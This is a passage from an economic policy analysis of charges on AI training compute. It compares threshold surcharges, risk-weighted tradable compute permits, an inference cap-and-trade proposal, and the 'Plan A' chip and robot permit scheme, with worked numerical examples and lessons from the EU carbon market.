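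At $139 million per 10^26 FLOP, New York's two tests set almost the same threshold. If the price of compute halved, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the dollar test would become the harder one to meet. The amount of compute needed to reach a fixed dollar threshold therefore rises as compute gets cheaper.

A threshold in FLOP covers more and more models. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 did by 2024, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, report. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how this will continue. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training released models, and divided that among large and small models as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts are:

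| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

Public information about 2026 suggests that the largest training runs are growing more slowly than the forecast's medians imply. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, at half of 10^27 FLOP, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26. Both facts are consistent with the forecast, which gives an interval of zero to five models above 10^27 FLOP in 2026. Developers also keep the compute of many closed models secret, so a count of public estimates would probably be too low.

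A threshold tied to the frontier, shown in the last row of the table, covers about 15 new models every year, so the charge stays on the largest runs and the tax office's work stays manageable. But it requires the government to know the size of the largest run, and it weakens the charge on whoever sets the record. Suppose the threshold is half the largest run of the previous year, with a 100 percent surcharge above it. A leader that adds 10^26 FLOP to a record run pays $139 million more in surcharge. The addition also raises next year's threshold by 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which saves the leader $70 million, or half the added surcharge, if it trains another model above the threshold that year. The higher threshold lowers its rivals' charges too.

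A government could avoid this by publishing thresholds several years ahead, for example doubling them each year whatever developers do. It would need a way to adjust them if forecasts turned out wrong. Pistillo and colleagues describe two examples of this kind of power. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, let the Secretary of Commerce change the threshold for its reporting rules. Legislatures usually guard their power over taxes more closely, so they may be reluctant to let an agency decide who pays.

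Pistillo and colleagues also discuss using several thresholds, with heavier obligations at each. For a charge, the marginal rate would rise modestly at each threshold, so a mistake about where danger begins would matter less. With the single threshold in the worked example, an advance that let the developer get the same result from 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10.4 × 10^26 would cut its surcharge from $748 million to $26 million. Sammet and Wale saw this problem in steep schedules.

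### How quickly a fixed schedule loses force

In the worked example, doubling the price halves the size of the run. If the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year, that halving offsets ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years of growth, or about five months, and tripling the price offsets about eight months. With growth of fourfold or sixfold a year, the ends of Epoch AI's range, doubling the price offsets 6.0 or 4.6 months respectively.

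A constant surcharge therefore delays each size of run by a few months but doesn't slow growth after that. It also holds a developer at the threshold only briefly. The developer that stops at 5 × 10^26 FLOP under a 200 percent surcharge would start to exceed that threshold once the run it would choose without the charge passed 15 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take less than three months at fivefold annual growth. To hold the run at the threshold for a year, the surcharge would have to reach about 940 percent, and the total price would have to keep rising fivefold each year after that.

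The threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. A developer that trains at 10^26 FLOP today would reach 5 × 10^26 in one year at the same growth rate, and one that trains at 10^25 would reach it in about two years and five months. By then, a charge designed for the largest runs would apply to fairly ordinary ones.

Better algorithms weaken the charge further, because a developer can get the same capability from less compute. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI output by the token, raises a related objection to taxing inference compute. If a model needs half the FLOP to produce the same 1,000 tokens, the tax halves even though the tokens replace just as much human work. A charge on training is partly meant to make developers use less compute, so their doing so defeats its purpose only if the aim is to restrain what models can do.

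How much progress a price increase offsets depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. If they halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and doubling the price offsets 3.6 months of progress. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, doubling the price offsets 3.1 months, and if they cut it to a tenth, 2.1 months.

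Single improvements can be large as well. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5- to 30-fold would. In the worked example, offsetting gains of that size would require a surcharge of 400 to 2,900 percent. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models with less than a sixth of the training tokens. Such gains may not hold for the largest models. Developers would have pursued many of them without a charge, but a higher price for compute gives them more reason to look.

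### Competition and smaller developers

A high threshold exempts most developers. Reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs nearly $700 million before any surcharge, far more than a university or small company can afford. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on all training would discourage firms from adapting existing models to their own needs, but a threshold largely avoids this problem. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether an adapted model counts as a continuation of the original run. If it does, a firm that uses 10^24 FLOP to adapt a very large model would owe $1.4 million under the 100 percent surcharge, and might owe the entire fee under a notch.

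The harder case is a developer trying to catch up with the leaders. Sammet and Wale concede that companies that already have large models in use would gain an advantage, because the tax would not apply to past training. An established developer that trained at 10.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the surcharge took effect paid $1.44 billion. A newcomer would pay $2.19 billion for a run of the same size, or 52 percent more. Better algorithms would narrow this gap, since the newcomer would probably need less compute, but a threshold tied to the frontier would address it more directly. Such a threshold would also help followers close in on the leader, and in the formal model's worked example, a closer race was slightly more dangerous.

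California's law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A charge could use a similar test to exempt small firms, though this would also exempt a startup with billions in investment and little revenue.

A cloud tariff would be worse for competition than a tax. Google sells compute to Anthropic and trains competing models on its own chips. A tariff on customers would raise Anthropic's costs, leave Google's unchanged and give Google the proceeds. Competition authorities might object to this even if there were no agreement between cloud providers.

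Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers might stop training just below a regulatory threshold and release models with errors and biases that more training would have fixed. A kink creates the same incentive if the rate is high enough, as in the 200 percent case above. Developers could cut the work of making a model behave well first, since it comes largely at the end of training. Exempting that work would help, if the tax office could recognise it.

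### When developers and governments disagree about risk

A corrective tax is even harder to set when developers and the government disagree about the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models how this disagreement affects taxes, using one developer that sells licences for an algorithm over two periods. Releasing the algorithm to a limited number of users in the first period can reveal how harmful it is, and the developer can withdraw it in the second. The developer bears only a small part of the harm and tends to expect less harm than the government does.

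A tax equal to the actual harm, collected afterwards, works if everyone agrees about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases the algorithm too widely. Taxing the expected harm in advance avoids this, but the government would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs to get the size of the trial right. It can't observe those beliefs, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. A single rate suits the average developer, so the most optimistic developers run trials that are too large and the least optimistic run trials that are too small. A limit on the number of users, followed by a decision to approve or withdraw the algorithm, gives the best result even if the government doesn't know what developers believe.

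Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo developed this conclusion as they revised their paper. In the 2023 version, they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough on its own, and favoured combining testing with liability for harm. In the September 2024 revision, they extended the analysis to include disagreement about the risks.

The result does not carry over directly to training runs, because the tax in the model is on licences sold. An advantage of a charge per FLOP over a tax on actual harm is that the developer knows the bill in advance, however safe it thinks its AI model is. But a developer that fears a disaster will still value scale less than one that doesn't, so the two will choose runs of different sizes under the same surcharge, as in the rows of the table above.

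Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax with a sudden jump can match their approval rule, if it takes all the revenue of a developer that departs from the best choice. The equivalent for training would be a notch with a fee so high that nobody would pay it, which amounts to a limit on the size of runs. In their model such a limit has no drawback, because the government knows what the algorithm is worth to users and developers differ only in their beliefs about harm. Developers of large models also differ in how much they can achieve with more compute. A strict limit would stop very valuable runs as well as wasteful ones, while a surcharge would let the developer with the most to gain pay and continue.

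## Tradable permits for computation

Tradable permits would let the government cap the total amount of training while the developers with the most to gain from compute buy permits and continue. Unlike a fixed surcharge, a cap stays effective as training runs grow, because permit prices rise automatically when developers want more compute.

*LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the risks of language models, called for pilot projects to test the idea. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, developed it further in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum.

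### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes a scheme that would work as follows:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using a compute threshold and other signs of what the model will be able to do.
2. It caps the total compute that all high-stakes runs may use in a given period.
3. Developers obtain permits measured in units of compute, some or all of them at auction.
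4. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings set a multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs for each unit of compute.
5. Developers buy and sell permits among themselves.
6. The regulator audits at random, and penalties escalate.

Compute is a convenient unit for permits, partly because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, a regulator can measure it before training starts. It works much less well as a measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as even further removed from risk than a model's capabilities are, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Christoph agrees that compute is not the same as harm, and his multiplier is meant to bring the two closer together.

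He gives no prices, so suppose permits cost $50 million per 10^26 FLOP and a developer plans a run of 10^27 FLOP. At the earlier price of $139 million per 10^26 FLOP, the compute costs $1.39 billion.

| Risk multiplier | Permits needed (10^26 FLOP) | Cost of permits | Added to the cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | $250m | 18% |
| 1 | 10 | $500m | 36% |
| 1.5 | 15 | $750m | 54% |

The percentages would be the same for a run a fifth as large, provided it also counted as high-stakes. Permits therefore work like a flat tax on every run above the threshold. They make these runs more expensive relative to exempt ones, but they don't make the largest runs more expensive relative to others above the threshold unless evaluators give bigger models higher multipliers. If a developer needs permits for its whole run once it crosses the threshold, there is also a notch, or sudden jump in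 cost. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a multiplier of 1, crossing the threshold would add $50 million to the cost of the run.

The multiplier does affect how much compute a developer uses for training. The developer in the earlier example, for which each doubling of compute is worth $1 billion, would train at 10.4 × 10^26 FLOP without any charge. It would choose 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP at a multiplier of 0.5 and 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 1.5.

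### What a good rating is worth

On the 10^27 FLOP run, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.5 saves the developer $500 million. That would buy 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP for safety experiments, or pay 1,000 researchers $500,000 each for a year. A developer that could earn the better rating for less than $500 million would have a purely financial reason to do so. This incentive is the scheme's main attraction, since a plain compute tax does not reward safety work and may reduce the amount developers do.

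The same $500 million would put strong pressure on the evaluators. Each tenth of a point on the multiplier is worth $50 million to the developer. If an evaluation costs $5 million, the developer could offer ten times the fee for a multiplier one tenth of a point better and break even. Few developers would offer a bribe, but any developer could hire the evaluator with the most lenient method, dispute every finding, or train its models to do well on the tests that set the rating. Christoph also suggests that countries recognise each other's audits, which would let developers seek audits in the most lenient country. A regulator could reduce the pressure by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from the auction revenue.

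Timing is also a problem, because the developer needs its permits before the run but evaluators can test the model only once it exists. They could rate the developer's previous model and general safeguards, though the new model may behave differently. Alternatively, the developer could buy permits at 1.5 and sell some back after a good evaluation. It would have to pay the full $750 million upfront, which is harder for a startup than for Google.

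The multiplier also changes how much computation the cap allows. Suppose the government issues permits for 20 × 10^26 FLOP. If every developer gets a multiplier of 0.5, they can use a total of 40 × 10^26 FLOP for training. If every developer gets 1.5, they can use only 13.3 × 10^26. This is reasonable if a multiplier of 0.5 really means half the danger. But if evaluators become more lenient over time, the cap rises without anyone voting to raise it. The regulator could rescale the multipliers so that they always average 1, but then one developer's better rating would make its competitors' permits more expensive.

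A more general reason to doubt the multiplier is that it sets an exchange rate between compute at one developer and compute at another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can do better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even with well-chosen exchange rates. Compute held by a careful developer may not be a perfect substitute for compute held by a careless one.

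Audits would need very large penalties. A developer with a multiplier of 1.5 saves $750 million by hiding the run. If random audits catch one hidden run in ten, the fine has to exceed $7.5 billion to make hiding unprofitable. Escalating penalties would work poorly because a developer makes few runs of this size, and the first breach could be the one that matters. With so few runs, a regulator could audit every one it knows about and use random checks only at data centres with no declared runs.

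### A cap that exempts training

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a cap on inference for customers and leave training alone. They want to reduce energy use and help universities and small companies compete, and they fear that a cap on training would damage research. Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances each year according to the formula

A = O × B × C.

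O is the company's output, measured as the FLOP it uses. B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the government can lower for a company that broke the rules the year before or behaves like a monopolist. A company that needs E units of power per FLOP can perform F = A ÷ E FLOP.

Suppose a company uses 10^27 FLOP and C is 1. If it needs 20 percent less power per FLOP than the benchmark, its allowances cover 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, and it can sell the surplus or save it for later. If it needs 25 percent more power per FLOP, its allowances cover 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The formula rewards using less power per FLOP, so a company that becomes more efficient may do more computation. If every company matched the benchmark, none would have to reduce its computation.

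Bornstein and Bedi nevertheless prove that companies use fewer FLOP under their scheme. In their model, a company without a cap chooses its FLOP, x, to maximise

−x^(−k) − a × x.

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as x grows, at a speed set by k. The second is the cost of computing at a per FLOP. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Under the cap, the company can also sell y FLOP of allowances at a price b, or buy them if y is negative, as long as x + y is no more than F. It will use or sell everything it has, so y = F − x. Each FLOP it uses now costs a + b, because it could have sold the allowance instead, and the best choice becomes

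x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

This is smaller than before whenever b is above zero. F does not appear in the answer, so the proof does not depend on the size of the cap. The proof shows that a price on FLOP reduces their use, and a tax of b would have the same effect.

The numerical experiments are plots of these formulas. In one set, Bornstein and Bedi vary the cost a, first with b fixed at 0.01 and then with b equal to the square root of a, and the company uses fewer FLOP in both cases. In another, they show that a company with a large enough free allocation is better off than without the scheme. With a and b both at 0.01 and k at 1, for example, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 7.1 and is better off if it receives more than 8.3 units free.

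But they choose b in advance instead of deriving it from supply and demand. If every company were identical and received 8.3 units but wanted only 7.1, all would try to sell and the price would fall. If each received 7.1, nobody would trade and each would be slightly worse off than before. The gains in the plots are possible only if some other company is short of allowances.

The model also treats F as fixed, although the formula makes it depend on output. Bornstein and Bedi mention the two-year rolling average that the European carbon market uses to measure output. Under that rule, one extra FLOP today would raise the company's output figure by half a FLOP in each of the next two years. A company at the benchmark would get the whole allowance back, so if the price stayed steady, its only real disadvantage would be the two-year wait.

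Exempting training leaves out most of the compute at some developers. Gan reports that at least 73 percent of one frontier laboratory's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. He also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research and customers. A charge on serving customers therefore makes training cheaper by comparison. If a chip earns $4 an hour from customers and the allowances for that hour cost 50 cents, the developer gives up only $3.50 by using the chip for training.

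Whether the developer then trains more depends on where the value of training comes from. If all of it comes from selling inference, the charge also takes 12.5 percent off what a larger run will earn. The cost and benefit of scale fall by the same proportion, so the size of the run doesn't change. A developer that trains to attract investors or to automate its own research loses less of the benefit, so it would train more. Developers could also train smaller models for longer, which moves compute from inference, which is capped, to training, which is exempt. None of this would specifically raise the cost of the largest runs.

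### Choosing between a tax and a cap

The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and quotas in 1974, and most economists still start from his result. A government that knows what restraint will cost can get the same outcome with either. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997) explains that when the government doesn't know, a tax fixes the cost of the last unit but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap fixes the quantity but leaves the cost uncertain.

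The uncertainty would be very large for training compute. Suppose four identical developers buy compute at $139 million per 10^26 FLOP, and the government wants them to use 20 × 10^26 FLOP in total. It believes that each doubling of a run is worth $1 billion to its developer. If it is right, either a tax of $150 million per 10^26 FLOP or a cap with permits at the same price would produce that total. The table shows what happens if the government is wrong about the value of a doubling. Totals are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

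| Value of a doubling | Total with no rule | Total under the tax | Permit price under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | 21 | 10 | $5m |
| $1bn | 42 | 20 | $150m |
| $2bn | 83 | 40 | $438m |

If each extra 10^26 FLOP does $150 million of harm regardless of how much training there is, the tax is right in all three rows because it equals the harm. The cap is right in all three rows if training does little harm up to 20 × 10^26 FLOP but causes a catastrophe beyond that.

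Weitzman's formula covers the cases in between. Let c be how fast the value of another unit falls as total training grows, h how fast the harm from another unit rises, and σ (sigma) the standard deviation of the government's error about the value. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2c²).

The tax is better if c is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger. In the middle row of the table, c is about $14 million per unit. With an error of $25 million, the tax is better by $16 million if h is $4 million per unit, and the cap is better by the same amount if h is $24 million per unit. The formula assumes straight lines and small errors, so for errors as large as those in the table it is only a guide to which policy is better, not by how much.

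For climate change, Pizer simulated the best tax and the best permit system and found gains of $337 billion from the tax and $69 billion from the permits. The tax did better because one more tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whatever the year's total. Nobody knows whether AI is similar. People who expect the danger to start suddenly at some level of capability have a reason to prefer a cap. However, they usually mean the capability of a single model, and a cap would fix total computation rather than the size of the largest run, so one developer could use all 20 units on a single run.

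Hill (2024) gives caps better support in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*. Weitzman assumed that the government could put probabilities on the costs. When it can't do so for the slope of the cost curve and judges each policy by its worst case, the best permit scheme does better than the best tax. The slope in the table quadruples from the top row to the bottom, and a government would have little basis for saying which row is most likely.

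The government could also use a hybrid, issuing permits for 20 units but selling more at a fixed trigger price, say $200 million. In the top two rows nobody buys the extra permits. In the bottom row developers buy 14 more units, and the price stops at $200 million instead of rising to $438 million. Pizer found that, for climate policy, the best hybrid did slightly better than the best tax. But a government that feared a catastrophe beyond 20 units would probably not want to sell extra permits.

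### Lessons from the European carbon market

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, is the model for much of Christoph's scheme. Each permit covers one tonne of carbon dioxide. After the 2008 financial crisis companies needed fewer permits, but the cap did not change and the price crashed. Companies had 1.75 billion unused permits left when the trading period ended in 2012, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). Their average annual emissions between 2013 and 2025 were lower, at 1.5 billion tonnes. The surplus was also partly due to about 1.1 billion credits for projects abroad, which companies could use in place of permits. A compute scheme that gave credits for, say, safety research would loosen its cap in the same way.

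The repair was slow. The EU decided in 2015 to create a reserve that withdraws permits when there are too many, but it didn't start operating until 2019. If the surplus exceeds 1,096 million permits, the reserve takes in 24 percent of it. If the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve takes in only the excess over 833 million. If the surplus falls below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million permits. WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026) reports that the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion permits from the reserve by the end of 2024. A year later the surplus was down to 1.02 billion. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* reports that emissions in the sectors covered have fallen by about half since 2005. Some of that fall would have happened without a cap.

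Over-allocation would probably be a smaller problem for compute. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a cap set at twice the right level would start to bind within half a year. The more lasting risk is that the cap becomes so tight, and permits so expensive, that developers press the government to loosen it.

Europe is going through a version of this now with its carbon market. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits and keep them in the reserve. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that in July it proposed slowing the cap's decline, which is due to be 4.4 percent a year from 2028, to 3.7 percent a year from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036. The reserve would take in 12 percent of the surplus instead of 24. By November a leaked compromise included concessions on free permits and foreign credits, according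 to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). A developer that expects a government to loosen a computing cap in the same way will keep building data centres for runs that the cap does not yet allow.

Free permits have also lasted a long time. Between 2013 and 2025 the EU gave away 9.23 billion permits and auctioned 8.78 billion, by the European Commission's count. It gives permits away mainly to stop factories from moving abroad. Free allocation for some industries was due to end in 2034, and the July proposal would move that date to 2038. Auctions raised €38.8 billion in 2024, according to MLex's *EU carbon market drives sharp fall in power-sector emissions, report says* (2025), so the free permits are a large gift.

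A free permit still discourages training at the margin, because a developer that uses it gives up the chance to sell it. But *Marketable Permits*, from ACUS, an American government body that studies administrative procedure, warns that allocating permits by past use gives companies a reason to inflate that use beforehand. For example, a government might announce that developers will receive permits each year for 80 percent of the compute they used in 2027. At a permit price of $50 million per 10^26 FLOP, every 10^26 FLOP used in 2027 would earn permits worth $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years, while the compute would cost $139 million. Developers would profit from running their chips on anything at all in 2027, so the rule would lead to the largest training runs in history just before the limits took effect.

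### Hoarding and market power

A company that needs carbon permits can usually find a seller. Financial firms did about 62 percent of the trading in European carbon markets in 2025, when those markets were worth €777 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms drive majority of EU carbon market activity in 2025* (2026). Permits for the largest training runs would have perhaps five serious buyers. Banks might trade them too, since Gupta's *AI compute has a governance problem* reports that three derivatives exchanges announced contracts on the price of compute in 2026. But a bank can only resell permits that someone is willing to sell to it, and a developer may prefer to keep its permits rather than let a rival buy them.

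In the example with four developers, each holds permits for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, worth $750 million at the expected price. If the leader thinks that a rival's next model would cost it $2 billion in lost sales, it can pay the rival well over the market price for its permits and leave them unused. Total training falls to 15 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cap holds and a regulator that looks only at the total would see nothing wrong. Hoarding might reduce the risk of disaster a little, since raising the follower's costs did so in Jensen and colleagues' worked example, but it would also help one company dominate the industry. ACUS notes that free allocation increases the risk of monopoly and that auctions tend to lower it. With five bidders, however, each can hold down the auction price by asking for fewer permits than it wants.

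Outsiders could hoard permits as well. *Buy and Retire Polluters' Rights to Emit CO2* explains how private individuals can buy carbon permits and never use them, which lowers the cap for everyone else. A foundation worried about AI could do the same with compute permits. At $50 million per 10^26 FLOP permit, ten permits would cost $500 million and remove enough compute for one run of 10^27 FLOP, though the foundation's purchases would raise the price.

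Letting developers save permits from one year to the next makes hoarding easier. A developer that receives 5 × 10^26 FLOP of permits a year could save them for four years and then use 20 × 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Most developers would want to save, since the price of permits would rise quickly under a fixed cap. They would train less now and more later, when each unit of compute produces a more capable model. The year of emission matters little for carbon dioxide, which builds up in the atmosphere over decades, and *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* favours saving for such pollutants. Weitzman is more sceptical in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, where his model shows that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity does better than permits that companies can move between years.

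A government could make permits expire after a year and limit how many each developer may hold, which would stop one developer from using the whole cap on a single run. If no developer could hold more than a quarter of the permits in the example, the largest possible run would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a multiplier of 1, or 10 × 10^26 FLOP at a multiplier of 0.5. But the holding limit would then restrain the largest runs more than the permit price did, and the developer that valued compute most could no longer get a larger run by outbidding the others.

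## A traded cap on the number of AI chips

Christoph's permits would limit how much computation developers use for training. A government could instead limit the number of chips and let companies decide what to run on them. The most detailed proposal of this kind is in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. *AI 2040* recommends the policies in this scenario, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that governments will adopt them. Plan A aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, from about 2030 to 2040.

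### Permits to build chips and robots

In Plan A the participating countries form a Consortium and agree to limit growth in their production of chips and robots to fourfold a year. The cap covers robots because, once AI can run factories, robots could build chip plants and more robots very quickly. Companies buy permits at auction and can trade them freely. They may run AI-enabled industry only in special economic zones, which inspectors monitor closely. The government pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend", which reaches $45,000 in 2032.

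The US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalent chips. If the chip figure covers all chips in use, it is nearly 2,900 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The cap is very loose by today's standards, since 5 billion H100s at 40 percent utilisation could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four minutes. It is fairly tight compared with the trend. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's size in 2025, it would reach 3.9 × 10^31 FLOP in 2032 and occupy all 5 billion chips for 226 days.

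In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year. The two figures may refer to different periods. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, quotes a supplement to the scenario in which the stock of chips grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 26 to 100 percent a year until 2040.

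Robot permits cost about $200,000 each in the scenario, but that is little guide to the price of a chip permit because chips have a separate cap. The size of the dividend doesn't determine the price either. If robot numbers quadruple in 2032, 60 million of the 80 million robots are new, and their permits raise $12 trillion. Paying $45,000 to each of 340 million Americans costs $15.3 trillion, so chip permits might have to raise the other $3.3 trillion, or about $880 for each new H100 equivalent. If only adults receive the dividend, robot permits could pay for nearly all of it.

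### How governments would track the chips

A chip cap works only if governments know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* lists three steps: take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put both in secure data centres that each side can audit. Joint control is the easiest step because only a few companies can design AI chips.

A second post, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, describes how the regulation works day to day. Chip factories, their customers and data centres all register with the government and submit to inspections. Customers need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Eventually, either China or the United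 States can stop the chips at any time through software on them.

The post's guess is that the rules on registration, inspection and security would raise chip prices by a few percent, which the usual 30 percent annual fall in the price of computation would soon cancel out. That guess leaves out scarcity under the cap, which would also raise prices, possibly by much more.

The scheme would at first exclude phones and personal computers. Plan A estimates that linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and personal computers would be enough to train one frontier model. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from its current level, Plan A proposes extending the permits to it, redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI, or both.

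### The effect on large and small runs

A cap makes chips scarce for every use. Take again the three developers who plan runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and suppose nobody else wants chips. At $139 million per 10^26 FLOP they would use 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but the cap leaves enough chips for only 4.9 × 10^26. If each doubling of a run is always worth the same to its developer, as in the surcharge example, the price has to rise by 25 percent to bring demand down to the supply, and every run shrinks by 20 percent.

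Adding the earlier quota of 3 × 10^26 FLOP per run cuts total demand at the original price to 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than the cap allows. The permits therefore become worthless, the price returns to $139 million, and only the largest run shrinks.

| Planned run (FLOP) | Under the chip cap alone | With a limit of 3 × 10^26 per run as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
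| 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Change in the price of compute | +25% | none |

Companies that serve customers would want the spare chips, so the permits would probably keep some value. Whatever the permit price, the limit on training would still be the main reason the largest run shrank.

In the same example, a 25 percent rise adds 50 cents to a $2 chip-hour, or $21,900 over five years of constant use. That is the most a company would pay, before interest, for a permit to build one more chip. If the government gave the permits away, the rental price would still be $2.50 and the chip's owner would keep the 50 cents. Owners of chips built before the cap would keep the increase whether permits were sold or given away, unless they had to buy permits too.

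Plan A also limits training in other ways. Companies operate under a shared compute ceiling, and the Consortium decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost everything, the countries nearly stop making it more capable. Before then, Plan A calls for most progress to come from larger amounts of compute. Forethought explains that a very large model that reasons in readable text is probably easier to check than a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. The scheme therefore controls how fast training runs grow without trying to make big ones unattractive.

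### The cost to growth

The $200,000 permit price is the shadow price of the robot cap, which is the gain from one more robot after its costs. We can use it to estimate the lost output roughly. Suppose American companies would have built 160 million robots without the cap, and the gain from each extra robot falls steadily from $200,000 at 80 million robots to zero at 160 million. The cap then costs half of 80 million × $200,000, or $8 trillion over the robots' working lives.

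One possible reply is that the scenario's economy still grows extremely fast. Rodriguez and Cox put growth at about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and the scenario keeps it above 80 percent until 2039. Seven years at 80 percent would multiply output 61-fold. Kokotajlo says in Semafor's *View* column, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and the column's writer agrees that the plan leaves room for unprecedented growth.

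Even so, the scenario may understate the economic losses from the robot cap. If AI can do almost any thinking job, physical work becomes the bottleneck, and companies might pay far more than $200,000 for another robot. A higher permit price would bring in more revenue, but it would also mean that the work the cap prevented was worth more. Growth of 45 percent a year would still be extraordinary, but output would rise only 13-fold in seven years.

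### A tax on capital and a public dividend

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) examine the permits as a way to share the gains from AI. They treat the permits as equivalent to a capital tax on compute and robots, combined with a universal basic income that rises with the revenue.

In their framework, output needs physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, machines become the scarce input, and almost all income goes to whoever owns them. If the government then taxes capital income at a rate τ and shares out the proceeds equally, the variance of incomes is proportional to (1 − τ)². The permits in the example above cost 50 cents of each $2.50 that a new chip earns, or 20 percent. A 20 percent tax on all capital income would reduce the variance of incomes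 by 36 percent, since 0.8² is 0.64.

Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies pay before they build and inspectors watch the zones. But a small group would still own the chips and robots. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of these machines, would reduce inequality in ownership as well as income.

The comparison with a tax is less exact on who pays. The framework leaves market prices largely unspecified. Under a binding cap, companies that rent chips pay the 50 cents through a higher rental price, and the owners of older chips may gain. If demand for chips falls below the cap, permits sell for nothing and add nothing to the dividend, whereas a capital tax would still raise some money.

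### How countries would divide the cap

According to Forethought, the United States had 80 percent of the world's AI compute before the deal, China had 8 percent and everyone else had 12 percent. Under Plan A, the shares become 35, 20 and 45 percent by 2040. All three hold far more compute because the total grows about 10,000-fold, but the United States goes from having ten times as much as China to less than twice as much.

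No obvious rule produces this division. Equal caps per person would give China about four times as many chips as the United States, while caps based on existing stocks would preserve the ten-to-one American lead. China already has more industrial robots, so each government would probably want caps based on existing stocks for the machine it leads in and a different rule for the other.

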